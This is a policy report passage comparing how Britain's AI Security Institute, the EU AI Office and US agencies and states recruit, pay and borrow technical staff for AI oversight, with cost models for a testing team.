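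The best evidence on potential recruits may be in NIST's files. The centre began collecting names of people interested in working there in December 2025, before Burns's removal, Fall's resignation and the plan to move senior staff to the White House. If NIST compared how many of those people applied, accepted an offer or withdrew before and after April, it could roughly estimate how many recruits it had lost because of the turmoil. It would also have to ask them for their reasons, because a candidate who withdrew in August might have tired of waiting for an answer or received a better offer.

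## How do Britain, the European Union and US states staff AI oversight?

Britain has recruited more than 100 technical staff to test AI models, largely by exempting its AI Security Institute (AISI) from normal civil service rules on pay, hiring and nationality. The European Union's AI Office has far stronger powers over AI companies, but it hires under ordinary EU staff rules and has struggled to fill senior technical posts. New York is setting up an office to enforce its AI law, while California relies on existing agencies.

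### What AISI pays

The AI Security Institute (AISI) pays technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, according to its advertisement *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, which closed in September 2026. Each salary consists of a base and a "technical allowance". The lowest of the five levels has a base of £39,850 and an allowance of at least £25,150, while the highest has a base of £74,605 and an allowance of £70,395. Across the five levels, the allowance adds between 63% and 101% to the base.

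The base figures look like ordinary civil service salaries, so AISI probably pays 1.5 to 2 times what a general civil servant of the same rank earns. The premium over other technical civil servants is smaller, because many of them get allowances too. AISI also saves money on pensions, because it contributes 28.97% of the base salary and nothing on the allowance. At the top level, its contribution is about £21,600 a year, compared with about £42,000 if it were based on the full salary.

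AISI pays no more than CAISI, the American centre, when salaries are converted to dollars. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) converts AISI's top salary of £145,000 to about $195,000, slightly below CAISI's top salary. AISI's lowest salary is about $87,000 at the same exchange rate.

Pay rises little for those who run the institute. The AI Security Institute's *Director AISI* offered £100,000 to £162,500 in June 2026. A director who started near the bottom of that range would earn less than AISI's best-paid researchers. The top of the range is about the same as for an ordinary senior post, such as the one at the Cabinet Office, which manages the civil service, described in Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation director*.

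The New York Times reports that many AISI staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some called a "tour of duty". AISI's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, sold an early stake in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 investors were discussing a value of $900 billion. At that value, each £10,000 of his stake would have grown to £2.25 million, ignoring dilution from new shares.

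### Permission to hire differently

British departments must normally fill civil service jobs through fair and open competition, which a regulator, the Civil Service Commission, oversees. In 2024 AISI told the Commission that leading AI specialists were used to starting work about a week after applying. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the arrangement they agreed. By law, the Commission can exempt an appointment from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it. It gave AISI "Class Approvals", which cover a small number of hires at once, provided that the jobs are of a certain type and candidates pass technical and behavioural interviews. After monitoring the first hires, the Commission allowed AISI to make more, and it has since offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

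AISI still puts applicants through a demanding process. A candidate for the biology post sends a CV and short answers, has a screening interview, completes a take-home test and discusses it with an AISI specialist, then has a behavioural interview and a final conversation with senior leaders. The four interviews and the test would be hard to fit into a week. The Commission's account gives no average hiring time, so AISI's reputation for speed rests on testimony. The process probably helps AISI to identify good candidates, because people who do the work judge the technical test. GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* reports a concern that standard civil service methods, such as name-blind applications and uniform interview panels, can make unusual technical talent harder to spot.

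### Nationality and vetting

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, according to its *Careers* page. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American, leads a red team there. He joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. NIST could not hire a Briton with a similar background. AISI's non-technical staff have to meet the usual civil service rules, which favour Commonwealth citizens and people settled in Britain.

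Vetting still restricts who can be hired. Every new employee needs a criminal record check and a basic security check, but only some jobs require a clearance. Security Check (SC) clearance usually requires at least two years' recent residence in Britain, though the advertised biology post requires five. That post also requires Developed Vetting, the most thorough check, which normally requires about ten years' residence. A biologist who moved to London in 2024 would therefore struggle to get the job, even though her nationality would not rule her out.

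AISI's application form also asks whether candidates are citizens of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia or New Zealand. These countries share intelligence closely, so citizenship may still affect which work a person can do. GovInsider reports that clearance rules can keep experts without a long history in Britain from sharing their knowledge in classified meetings. A foreign specialist could then test a model but miss the discussion of how the government should respond.

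### Staff, money and research

AISI had about 250 employees in August 2025, around 90 of them technical, according to *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer. By July 2026 it had more than 100 technical staff, who had tested more than 30 models, according to DSIT (2026), the science and technology department that AISI is part of. The technical staff came from AI companies, universities, non-profit laboratories and the intelligence agencies. Early recruits included Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI.

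The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *About* gives its budget as £66 million a year, roughly nine times CAISI's. In October 2026 the government promised another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If 100 technical staff earned £110,000 on average, their pay and pensions would cost about £12.8 million, a fifth of the yearly budget. Raising each salary by £30,000 would cost another £3 million. AISI could therefore afford to pay more, so its £145,000 salary limit is presumably a political choice.

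AISI staff also have priority access to a public computing programme worth over £1.5 billion. They share the machines with other researchers, but few university laboratories could offer as much computing power.

AISI advertises opportunities to publish and freedom to pursue research without pressure to make a product. It has published results on American models quickly, releasing its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model in April 2026. The New York Times reports that AISI also keeps a lot of its research private, sharing it only with certain companies and government agencies. The biology post calls for people who can work with "appropriate discretion", so that team may publish less than others.

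In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving (2026) writes that he expected to give up most technical research when he left DeepMind to join the government. He found much more room for independent research than he had expected, because safety teams inside companies tend to pursue a narrow range of strategies. He concedes that some work is easier in a company, such as research that needs large-scale training or full access to a model's internals. The essay is also a recruiting pitch for his replacement, so it probably presents the job at its best.

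AISI says it has privileged access to AI companies' development approaches, but the New York Times reports that AISI's researchers don't receive information about how the top models are trained.

### Who has left

AISI does not appear to have published a turnover rate. The growth from about 90 technical staff to just over 100 could mean that twelve people joined and nobody left, or that forty joined and nearly thirty left.

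More is known about the institute's leaders, several of whom changed in 2026. Irving, by then chief scientist, said he was moving back to California for family reasons and would start a non-profit research organisation. Leung gave up her full-time post as chief technology officer at the end of September because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Adam Beaumont, a former intelligence official, had become interim director after Oliver Ilott, as Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported. By November the institute had two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

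That is a lot of change for a three-year-old organisation, but Irving planned to stay on as an adviser and Leung became vice-chair, so AISI can still call on both. Neither blamed pay or political interference, though people who leave on good terms rarely do. Irving wrote that friction with the rest of government had fallen as AISI produced results and earned more freedom.

### The EU AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission in Brussels, enforces the EU's AI Act. It recruits many of its specialists as contract agents, temporary staff on fixed pay scales. The Commission expects about 40 such jobs during 2027, if the budget allows, according to its *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). They are for technology specialists, lawyers, operations staff and paralegals, but the Commission doesn't say how many of each. Contracts last one year at first and can be extended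 to six.

Applicants to the EU's AI Office must be EU citizens and know two EU languages. They register in the database of EPSO, the EU's personnel selection office, and separately tell the AI Office they are interested. When a vacancy arises, officials search the applications for the best matches. They may then ask candidates to sit EPSO's multiple-choice tests, attend an interview, or do both. Passing the tests doesn't guarantee an offer. Applications for the 2027 jobs closed on 8 September 2026, so even someone who starts in January will have waited almost four months, and others could wait more than a year.

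Transformer reported in autumn 2025 that hiring took several months and some candidates accepted other jobs in the meantime. The Commission also seems to want a balance among the EU's 27 nationalities. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, doubted that any formal rule required this. But even an informal preference can slow a decision or exclude the best candidate. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, said the pool of European AI specialists was very small and many of them moved to the United States or to AI hubs such as London and Paris.

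Transformer found that recent advertisements had offered between $55,000 and $120,000. The European Commission points out that staff pay an EU tax instead of national income tax and may receive an allowance for living abroad. This makes the pay gap with Britain smaller than it looks. At 2025–26 tax rates, an AISI researcher on £145,000 keeps about £89,000 ($119,000) after income tax and national insurance.

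The AI Office can pay more for a few senior posts, but higher pay has not always filled them quickly. In 2024 it advertised for a lead scientific adviser at a basic salary of roughly €13,500 to €15,000 a month, or €162,000 to €180,000 a year, according to an estimate in RegImpact's *The AI Office is hiring a Lead Scientific Advisor for AI*. That is at least as much as AISI's top technical salary. Applications closed in December 2024, but both this post and the job of running the office's AI safety unit were still empty the following autumn.

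The office had more than 125 staff in autumn 2025 and planned to add 35 by the end of that year. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had argued that its compliance and safety units needed at least 200 between them. Forkast, a trade publication, estimates that the office will have about 165 staff after the European Commission makes 40 new hires. That estimate starts from 125, so either most of the 35 hires planned for 2025 didn't happen or Forkast used an outdated figure. The Commission gives the number of staff only as "more than 125".

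### What enforcement demands of the staff

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand information from developers, evaluate their models, order changes and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Technology specialists at the EU's AI Office build and run tests, as AISI's staff do, but they also investigate possible breaches alongside lawyers. The Commission already described the job this way in its first call for specialists in 2024, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring*.

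If a test suggests that a model can help someone build a weapon, AISI can show the company what went wrong and ask it to improve its safeguards. An AI Office specialist may have to show that the weakness breaches a legal duty, record every step so that someone else can repeat the test, and answer the company's objections. The company can then challenge a fine in court, with its own experts. The office needs both researchers and investigators, or a few people who can do both jobs, because a talented researcher might dislike much of this work and a good investigator might not be able to design the test. An investigation could also easily outlast a one-year contract.

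### New York, California and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already regulates banks and insurers. The office can make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It will also assess large developers, check their compliance and publish a yearly report (*What rules has New York placed on AI*, 2025). The state's attorney general will share responsibility for enforcement, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*.

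The New York State Department of Financial Services began recruiting for the office in early 2026. Its job posting, *Deputy Director, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety & Education (RAISE)*, describes a role overseeing companies' disclosures, managing "a team of experts" and coordinating with other authorities. The job seems closer to financial supervision than to AISI's research. The office's staff will mostly read companies' safety plans and incident reports, which takes fewer people and less computing power than testing the models, but they will still need someone who can tell when a company has run a weak test.

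California enforces its AI law, SB 53, through existing offices rather than a new regulator. Companies report serious safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, which mainly prepares for disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires, and the attorney general can sue companies that break the law. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, so officials in the two states will read much the same documents. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 and will bring in independent auditors a year later, which should leave the state with less technical checking to do itself.

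### The bodies compared

The table compares AISI and the EU AI Office with CAISI. It omits the state bodies because New York's office has not yet started enforcing its law and California has no dedicated office.

| | AISI (Britain) | AI Office (EU) | CAISSI (United States) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top advertised technical pay | £145,000 (about $195,000) | About $120,000 in 2025, with low tax; more for a few senior posts | $197,200 |
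| Staff | Over 100 technical, about 250 in all | More than 125 in all | Unclear, on $10 million a year |
| Who can apply | Almost any nationality for technical jobs | EU citizens | US citizens |
| Vetting | Basic checks for everyone, clearance for some | Character references; no clearance in the 2026 call | Background investigation for everyone, clearance for some |
| Powers over developers | None | Can demand information, evaluate models, order changes and fine | None |

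High pay alone can't explain AISI's success, since CAISI offered slightly more at the top of its pay range and much more at the bottom. Pay relative to other local jobs probably matters more. £145,000 is a high salary in London outside finance and the AI companies, while software engineers around San Francisco can earn $197,200 at many ordinary firms. AISI also pays well above the AI Office, and at least two of the office's staff moved to AISI in 2025. But Friederike Grosse-Holz had moved the other way, and three people are too few to show a pattern.

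Nationality rules probably help AISI more than its salaries do. For jobs that need no clearance, AISI can recruit foreign researchers like those who told Zwetsloot and colleagues that they might move to Britain. The American centre does not have this option.

AISI has also offered experts a research job with computing power, well-known colleagues and a reasonable chance to publish. These are close to what AI PhDs told CSET they wanted most. CAISI can offer some of the same things, but its budget is much smaller and its publications are in doubt.

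### Why this is not a clean experiment

AISI differs from the other two in so many ways that nobody can tell how much each difference helped it recruit. One difference is location. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and other AI companies have offices there, so many specialists can join AISI without moving. Few specialists live in Brussels, so the AI Office might have recruited fewer people even if it had copied AISI's pay and hiring rules in 2024.

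AISI has also had unusually steady political support. Rishi Sunak, a Conservative prime minister, set it up in 2023, and his Labour successors, Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham, both continued to back it. Until September 2026, its chief technology officer also advised the prime minister, which gave staff good reason to think their findings would reach someone powerful. AISI hired many of its best-known people before AI companies began making their largest offers.

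AISI's lack of legal power may make it more attractive to researchers, who can study models without having to build legal cases. But Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, warn that AISI depends on companies' goodwill for access to unreleased models, and that this access has been under threat. If Parliament gave AISI the power to demand access and punish refusals, it would need more lawyers and investigators, and some of its scientists might be less keen to stay.

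A fairer test of faster hiring may be possible within Britain. The Civil Service Commission has extended Class Approvals to other organisations, whose location and mandates stayed the same when their hiring rules changed. Comparing how long they took to hire technical staff and how many candidates withdrew, before and after the change, would help separate the effect of faster hiring from AISI's other unusual features.

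## What can an AI regulator do about the shortage?

A regulator can recruit better without matching industry pay, mainly by contacting candidates itself, letting specialists choose among them and making offers before companies do. It can also borrow experts from universities and non-profit organisations, or pay outside evaluators. It would still need its own experts to judge the quality of their work.

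The table lists the main remedies for a US agency. Most of the evidence on them comes from government hiring in general, not from AI oversight bodies.

| Remedy | Barrier it removes | Legal basis | Main objection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contact candidates directly | Few experts ever hear from a government recruiter | No new law needed | Pointless without posts to offer |
| Have specialists assess applicants | Personnel staff can't judge AI skills | Existing hiring rules | Takes specialists away from testing |
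| Match candidates to agencies centrally | Slow, repeated selection | OPM's existing powers | Agencies distrust each other's screening |
| Give former fellows a simpler route back | Fixed terms | Executive order or new law | Other applicants can't compete |
| Borrow staff from universities and non-profits | Federal pay limits | Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Funders may gain influence |
| Borrow company staff part-time | Lost salary and shares | Special government employee status | They can't work on matters that affect their employer |
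| Hire contractors | Federal pay limits and hiring rules | Procurement law | The agency has to check their work |
| Require outside audits | Too few government testers | New law | Developers pay the auditors |

### Better hiring

Only 19% of the AI PhDs in CSET's survey had ever been in contact with anyone about a government job, so writing to promising researchers is an obvious first step. Having one scientist at a testing centre spend two weeks a year on this would cost about $10,000, at the $250,000 per employee assumed earlier. During the Biden administration's recruitment drive in early 2024, applications for federal AI jobs doubled from similar periods in 2022 and 2023, according to Government Executive (2024). But agencies also planned more than 500 further AI posts, and OPM had just created special hiring authorities for AI staff, at least one of which lasts through 2028 (Government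 Executive, 2024). The doubling therefore doesn't show how much the outreach achieved.

Initial screening can still reject good applicants. Many federal job applications use a questionnaire in which applicants rate their own skills, and the Federation of American Scientists considers it effectively worthless for identifying technical talent. Someone who understands the system can claim to be an expert in everything. The Defense Department initially rejected a nationally recognised programmer because the résumé lacked the expected keywords.

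The Federation prefers a method in which specialists read every résumé and then interview the best candidates or set them exercises, while personnel staff make sure the process follows the rules. Britain's AI Security Institute already works in a similar way. The method mainly takes specialists' time. If two people each spent ten minutes on each of 200 résumés and then together interviewed 20 candidates for an hour each, they would need about 107 hours in total, or less than three weeks of one person's work. A testing centre can spare that time for an important post, but an agency without AI specialists would have to borrow some.

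Sharing candidates among agencies could save much of this effort, but agencies often share only a list. The Federation describes agencies that screened candidates again because they didn't trust another agency's assessment, and candidates whose list expired before anyone made them an offer. It proposes that agencies commit to funded posts before recruitment begins, interview on the same days and make offers within 48 hours.

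LawAI suggests OPM could go further and copy the system that assigns American medical graduates to hospitals for training. Candidates and employers each submit a ranked list, and a computer pairs them so that no candidate and employer would both prefer each other to their assigned matches. Suppose NIST and the Treasury each have one post, both rank Ana above Ben, and both candidates prefer NIST. The system sends Ana to NIST and Ben to the Treasury at once. Without it, the Treasury might wait weeks for Ana to decline before offering Ben the job.

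However, a match would have to be quick, because AI engineers can accept a company's offer while the government prepares it, whereas medical graduates need a training post to practise. It would also be more useful to Tech Force, which fills hundreds of similar jobs, than to a testing centre that needs two biologists with rare skills.

Making it easier to rehire people whose fixed terms end would help the government keep them. LawAI proposes that the president grant successful Tech Force fellows "non-competitive eligibility", which lets an agency hire them into a permanent job without opening it to other applicants. Former Peace Corps volunteers already have this status, usually for one to three years. Newhouse (2026) reports in *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* that a House bill from November 2026 would create a separate expedited path. Either change would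 cost little, but an agency would still need a vacancy and a salary the fellow would accept. Fellows have no guarantee of an industry job either, because Tech Force's partner companies made no firm commitments to hire them, according to Euronews (2025).

### The AI Talent Act

The AI Talent Act would write several of these practices into law. Democrats and Republicans in both houses of Congress introduced it in December 2025, according to Government Executive's *Bipartisan, bicameral bill looks to help the government hire more AI talent* (2025). The bill would set up "talent teams" in agencies to improve job announcements and assessments for technical posts, and a central team at OPM to lead recruitment shared across agencies. Agencies could exchange lists of qualified candidates. Specialists could rank applicants, and OPM could run an online platform for technical assessments, according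 to PolicyRisk's *AI Talent Act*.

Sponsors introduced the House version on 10 December 2025, and it went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform the same day. In June 2026, wtfvote.us' *AI Talent Act* listed no further action. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

Passing it might not change much without money. The Federation says that every administration in the past decade has called for talent teams, but that the teams have lacked budgets, authority and direct access to the managers who hire. The America First Policy Institute wants Congress to give Tech Force $50 million so that OPM can pay a third of each fellow's salary, or $50,000 each for 1,000 fellows. It also proposes letting each agency hire up to 20 AI experts outside the normal hiring and pay rules.

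### Borrowing experts

An agency can also use people who keep their jobs elsewhere. The table draws on *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), a report by the think tank Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) on how to bring in experts during an emergency.

| Route | Who can serve | Who pays | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, federally funded research centres and non-profits | The agency, the home employer or both | Two years, extendable to four |
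| Expert or consultant appointment | Anyone, including company staff | The agency, up to about $163,000 a year in 2025, unless the expert waives pay | No work that regular employees do, and no covering for staff shortages |
| Schedule A, critical need | Anyone | The agency | 30 days, extendable to 60 |
| Schedule A, university faculty | University teachers and researchers | The agency | 130 working days a year |

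The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 is the most useful of these routes for ordinary testing work. Staff borrowed under the Act can do almost any job except formally supervise federal employees. They could come from METR or Redwood Research, non-profits that employ specialists in testing AI models and making them safer. Consultants can't legally fill an evaluator's vacant post, and 60 days is too short for most projects.

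Agencies negotiate the cost with the home employer. If a scientist costs her university $240,000 a year and the two sides split the bill equally, the agency gets a full-time expert for $120,000. A charitable foundation can also give the university the money, so the expert may cost taxpayers nothing.

Agencies nevertheless make little use of the Act. GAO found that exchanges under it were fairly easy to run and cheaper than other ways of gaining expertise, according to FEDweek. According to LawAI, however, an assignment usually takes three to six months to arrange and can take a year. Some agencies have also handled the agreements badly, as an inspector general's audit of the housing department found (HUD OIG's *HUD Did Not Effectively Negotiate, Execute, or Manage Its Agreements*).

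### Who influences a borrowed expert?

Critics argue that borrowed experts may serve whoever funds their home employer. One disputed case is Ben Buchanan, who helped the Biden White House develop its AI policies. *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that he came from CSET, the Georgetown University think tank that ran the career survey. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, already at the White House, brought him in under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act.

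At the time, nearly all of CSET's money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also a major early investor in Anthropic. Buchanan helped design restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep export controls in place. Some critics see a conflict of interest in these connections.

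Buchanan replied that he had followed all legal and ethics rules and answered only to President Biden and senior White House staff. He added that President Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Examiner acknowledges that donors often choose to support people who already agree with them.

The payment records support Buchanan on his White House salary. Georgetown kept paying him, but the federal government reimbursed it every month, so the money didn't come from Moskovitz's foundation. Anthropic's support for the controls is also weak evidence of influence, because national security hawks with no stake in the company wanted them too. But reimbursement doesn't answer the broader complaint that a rich donor can help decide which experts become prominent enough for the government to borrow.

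Senator Ted Cruz made that complaint about federal AI policy generally in a July 2024 letter to the Commerce Department (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). He argued that large AI companies were influencing the administration from the inside through fellows paid by outside groups, and he asked the department to name everyone working there under the Act or similar programmes. Outsiders can't easily check how common these assignments are, because agencies don't have to report them to OPM, and GAO found that OPM lacked complete data on them.

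Fellowships raise the same concern. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that started with money from Open Philanthropy, has placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, as well as others in the Commerce and Defense Departments and the White House. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog, who calls the arrangement a conflict of interest. Horizon replies that it takes no policy positions and that the host office directs each fellow's work. Many fellows later receive government job offers, so the scheme also helps government recruit.

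The risk should be easier to control at a testing centre than in the White House, because a colleague can repeat a test, unlike a policy judgement. The centre could reimburse the full salary of each borrowed expert, publish the names of her employer and its main funders, and keep her away from decisions that affect them. Paying in full would remove the saving that makes borrowing attractive, but at $240,000 the scientist would still cost about as much as a regular employee. Guest researchers who remain employed by their universities need the same disclosure.

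### Borrowing from AI companies

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act excludes for-profit companies, where most people who have built frontier models work. The Defense Department has a separate exchange programme that includes such companies, and both LawAI and the America First Policy Institute want something similar for other agencies. LawAI acknowledges that these exchanges could let companies influence their regulators, and suggests time limits and disclosure as safeguards.

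An agency can appoint company staff as special government employees, who may serve up to 130 days in any year, or about half the working days. The ban on outside pay for government work doesn't apply to them, so a company can keep paying its engineer while she serves. This would remove most of the financial loss that deters mid-career engineers.

Working part-time for an oversight body wouldn't remove an OpenAI engineer's conflict of interest, so she couldn't test OpenAI's models and usually couldn't test a rival's either. She might help write general testing software if an ethics official agreed. Part-time company staff are therefore much less useful for the body's core work than they first appear.

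Outside experts might be more useful in an emergency, such as a cyberattack carried out by an AI system. LawAI proposes a national reserve of experts who would get their clearances in advance, train together perhaps twice a year and serve when called. The America First Policy Institute suggests a $100 million pilot at the Pentagon. But a company might refuse to release its experts in a crisis because that is when it would need them most. Several researchers at frontier AI companies told LawAI they would be less likely to join if the Department of Homeland Security ran the reserve.

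Temporary exchanges have also gone badly even when nobody had to leave the government or sell shares. GAO's *Cyber Workforce* (2026) examines a programme that let federal cybersecurity staff work temporarily at other agencies. Of the 634 people who applied, some of whom weren't eligible, eight completed an assignment before OPM effectively halted the programme.

### Contractors and compulsory audits

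Contractors can pay their staff more than federal law allows an agency to pay, and most of the ethics rules for federal employees don't apply to them. NIST already relies on them for some AI work. In December 2025 it chose MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, to run two centres, one on AI in manufacturing and one on cyber threats to critical infrastructure, according to MITRE (2025). Neither centre's main task is testing frontier models.

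New contracts often take several months to set up, so LawAI advises agencies to arrange them before they need help. For example, an agency could keep evaluators on a retainer and pay them only for the hours they work. The agency would have to ask who else pays the evaluators, since a firm that earns money from AI developers has a reason not to offend them. It would also need staff who could write a precise contract and recognise poor work.

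Illinois is shifting more of the checking to outside auditors. From January 2028, its law SB 315 will require each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state's emergency management agency. California and New York require no such audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes.

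To keep auditors independent, the law bars them from having any financial interest in the developer beyond their fee, which can't depend on the result, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $3 million per violation. My Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that a legislator named Didech argued that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work. Those firms will seek many of the same experts as the government, but they can pay more and employ non-citizens.

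Developers still choose and pay their auditors, which has caused serious problems elsewhere. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more honestly, and the factories cut their pollution.

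AI audits differ from pollution audits in many ways, but the experiment supports checking auditors' work. A regulator could repeat a random sample of the tests instead of all of them. If an audit relied on 50 tests and five were badly flawed, a random sample of ten would have a 69% chance of including at least one of the five. The regulator's staff would need the skill to run the tests properly and to tell a flaw from the normal variation between runs.

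They would also need to notice what the audit left out. An auditor may correctly report that a developer ran every test in its safety plan, even if the plan is weak, for instance because it allows a model only one attempt at each hacking task.

### Staff who leave for industry

Experts who learn to test AI models in government will become more attractive to AI companies. *The Labor Market for Bankers and Regulators* (Bond and Glode, 2014) studies the same problem in finance by modeling how workers of differing ability choose between banking and regulation. In the model, banks reward ability more than regulators do, while regulators offer other benefits, such as public service or the chance to learn. The most able workers mostly choose banking.

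Suppose a company pays an average AI engineer $180,000, a good one $300,000 and an outstanding one $800,000, while a regulator pays them $160,000, $180,000 and $197,000. Each values public service at $50,000 a year. Only the average engineer chooses the regulator, where the job is worth $210,000 to her. If a slump cut the good engineer's company pay to $220,000, he would choose the regulator too, because the job there is worth $230,000 to him, but he would leave when the industry recovered.

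In Bond and Glode's model, misconduct rises during a boom because banks hire away the best regulators just when there is more to regulate. In an extended version, young regulators learn on the job and the best move to banks in mid-career. An agency can therefore attract able people by training them well, but should expect to lose many of them. A long ban on industry jobs for former staff would keep some from leaving, but it would also remove one of their reasons for joining.

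There is evidence both that officials who hope for industry jobs work harder to prove their skill and that some do favours for future employers. DeHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015), in *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes*, traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. Overall, the prospect of a private job was associated with tougher enforcement, although some groups showed signs of leniency. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, found that more bank regulators left for the private sector in booms and in periods of intense enforcement. The departures during intense enforcement are more consistent with banks wanting people who understand strict rules than with banks rewarding leniency.

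In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Tabakovic and Wollmann found that patent examiners, by contrast, approved more patents for firms that later hired them, and that those patents seemed to be of lower quality. One possible reason for the difference is that SEC lawyers argue their cases in public against skilled opponents, while examiners make many decisions with little outside attention.

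Government AI testers who may later work for the companies they test have reasons to be both thorough and lenient. A tester who breaks through a company's safeguards shows her skill to a possible employer, which encourages thorough work. But she has only a few large developers to choose from, and if the results stay secret, few people would notice if she went easy on one of them. An agency can reduce this risk by having two people approve each result, having different staff repeat some tests, and publishing as much as it can.

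### Staffing a 30-person team

Suppose a testing centre has $7.5 million a year for technical staff, enough for 30 employees at $250,000 each. It could instead spend some of the money on experts borrowed for two years or on outside evaluators. The table compares three plans, using these invented assumptions:

- Employees stay for four years and borrowed experts for two. Both cost $250,000 a year and contribute nothing in their first six months.
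- Outside evaluators can start at once but cost $500,000 for a year of full-time work.
- Every three outside evaluators need one trained employee to set their tasks and check the results.

| | All employees | Mixed | Mostly outside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employees | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Borrowed experts | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Outside evaluators | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Useful work per year, in person-years | 26.3 | 23.3 | 15.4 |
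| Useful work if only 20 suitable people accept jobs as employees | 17.5 | 23.3 | 15.4 |

If the centre can find 30 good employees, it should hire them. Counting the first six months, a productive year from an employee costs about $286,000. Outside evaluators would be cheaper only if they charged less than about $190,000 a year, because the centre would also have to pay for checking.

If only 20 suitable people accept, the mixed plan is better, because without it the centre would leave $2.5 million unspent. The centre couldn't use that money to raise pay, because dividing it among 20 people would add $125,000 each, taking an engineer on $170,000 well past the usual $253,100 limit. Ten borrowed experts would do slightly more work than the six experts and two evaluators in the mixed plan. But outside evaluators may have equipment the centre lacks, such as a biology laboratory, and they can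 start immediately if a company releases a model unexpectedly.

Developers would pay for compulsory audits, but the team would still have to check them. If checking one audit took half a person-year, audits of five developers would use 2.5 of the mixed team's 23.3 person-years. The team would learn from the audits how each company manages risk, which it can't discover by testing models alone.

The centre should use its 20 employees for work that requires continuity and independent judgement. It might assign eight to general evaluation and software, five to hacking, four to biology and chemistry, and three to AI agents. Each group would then have at least two people who could take over if a colleague left for industry. Experts borrowed from universities could develop new test methods, which they could publish and take back with them. Employees would decide what each company's results mean.
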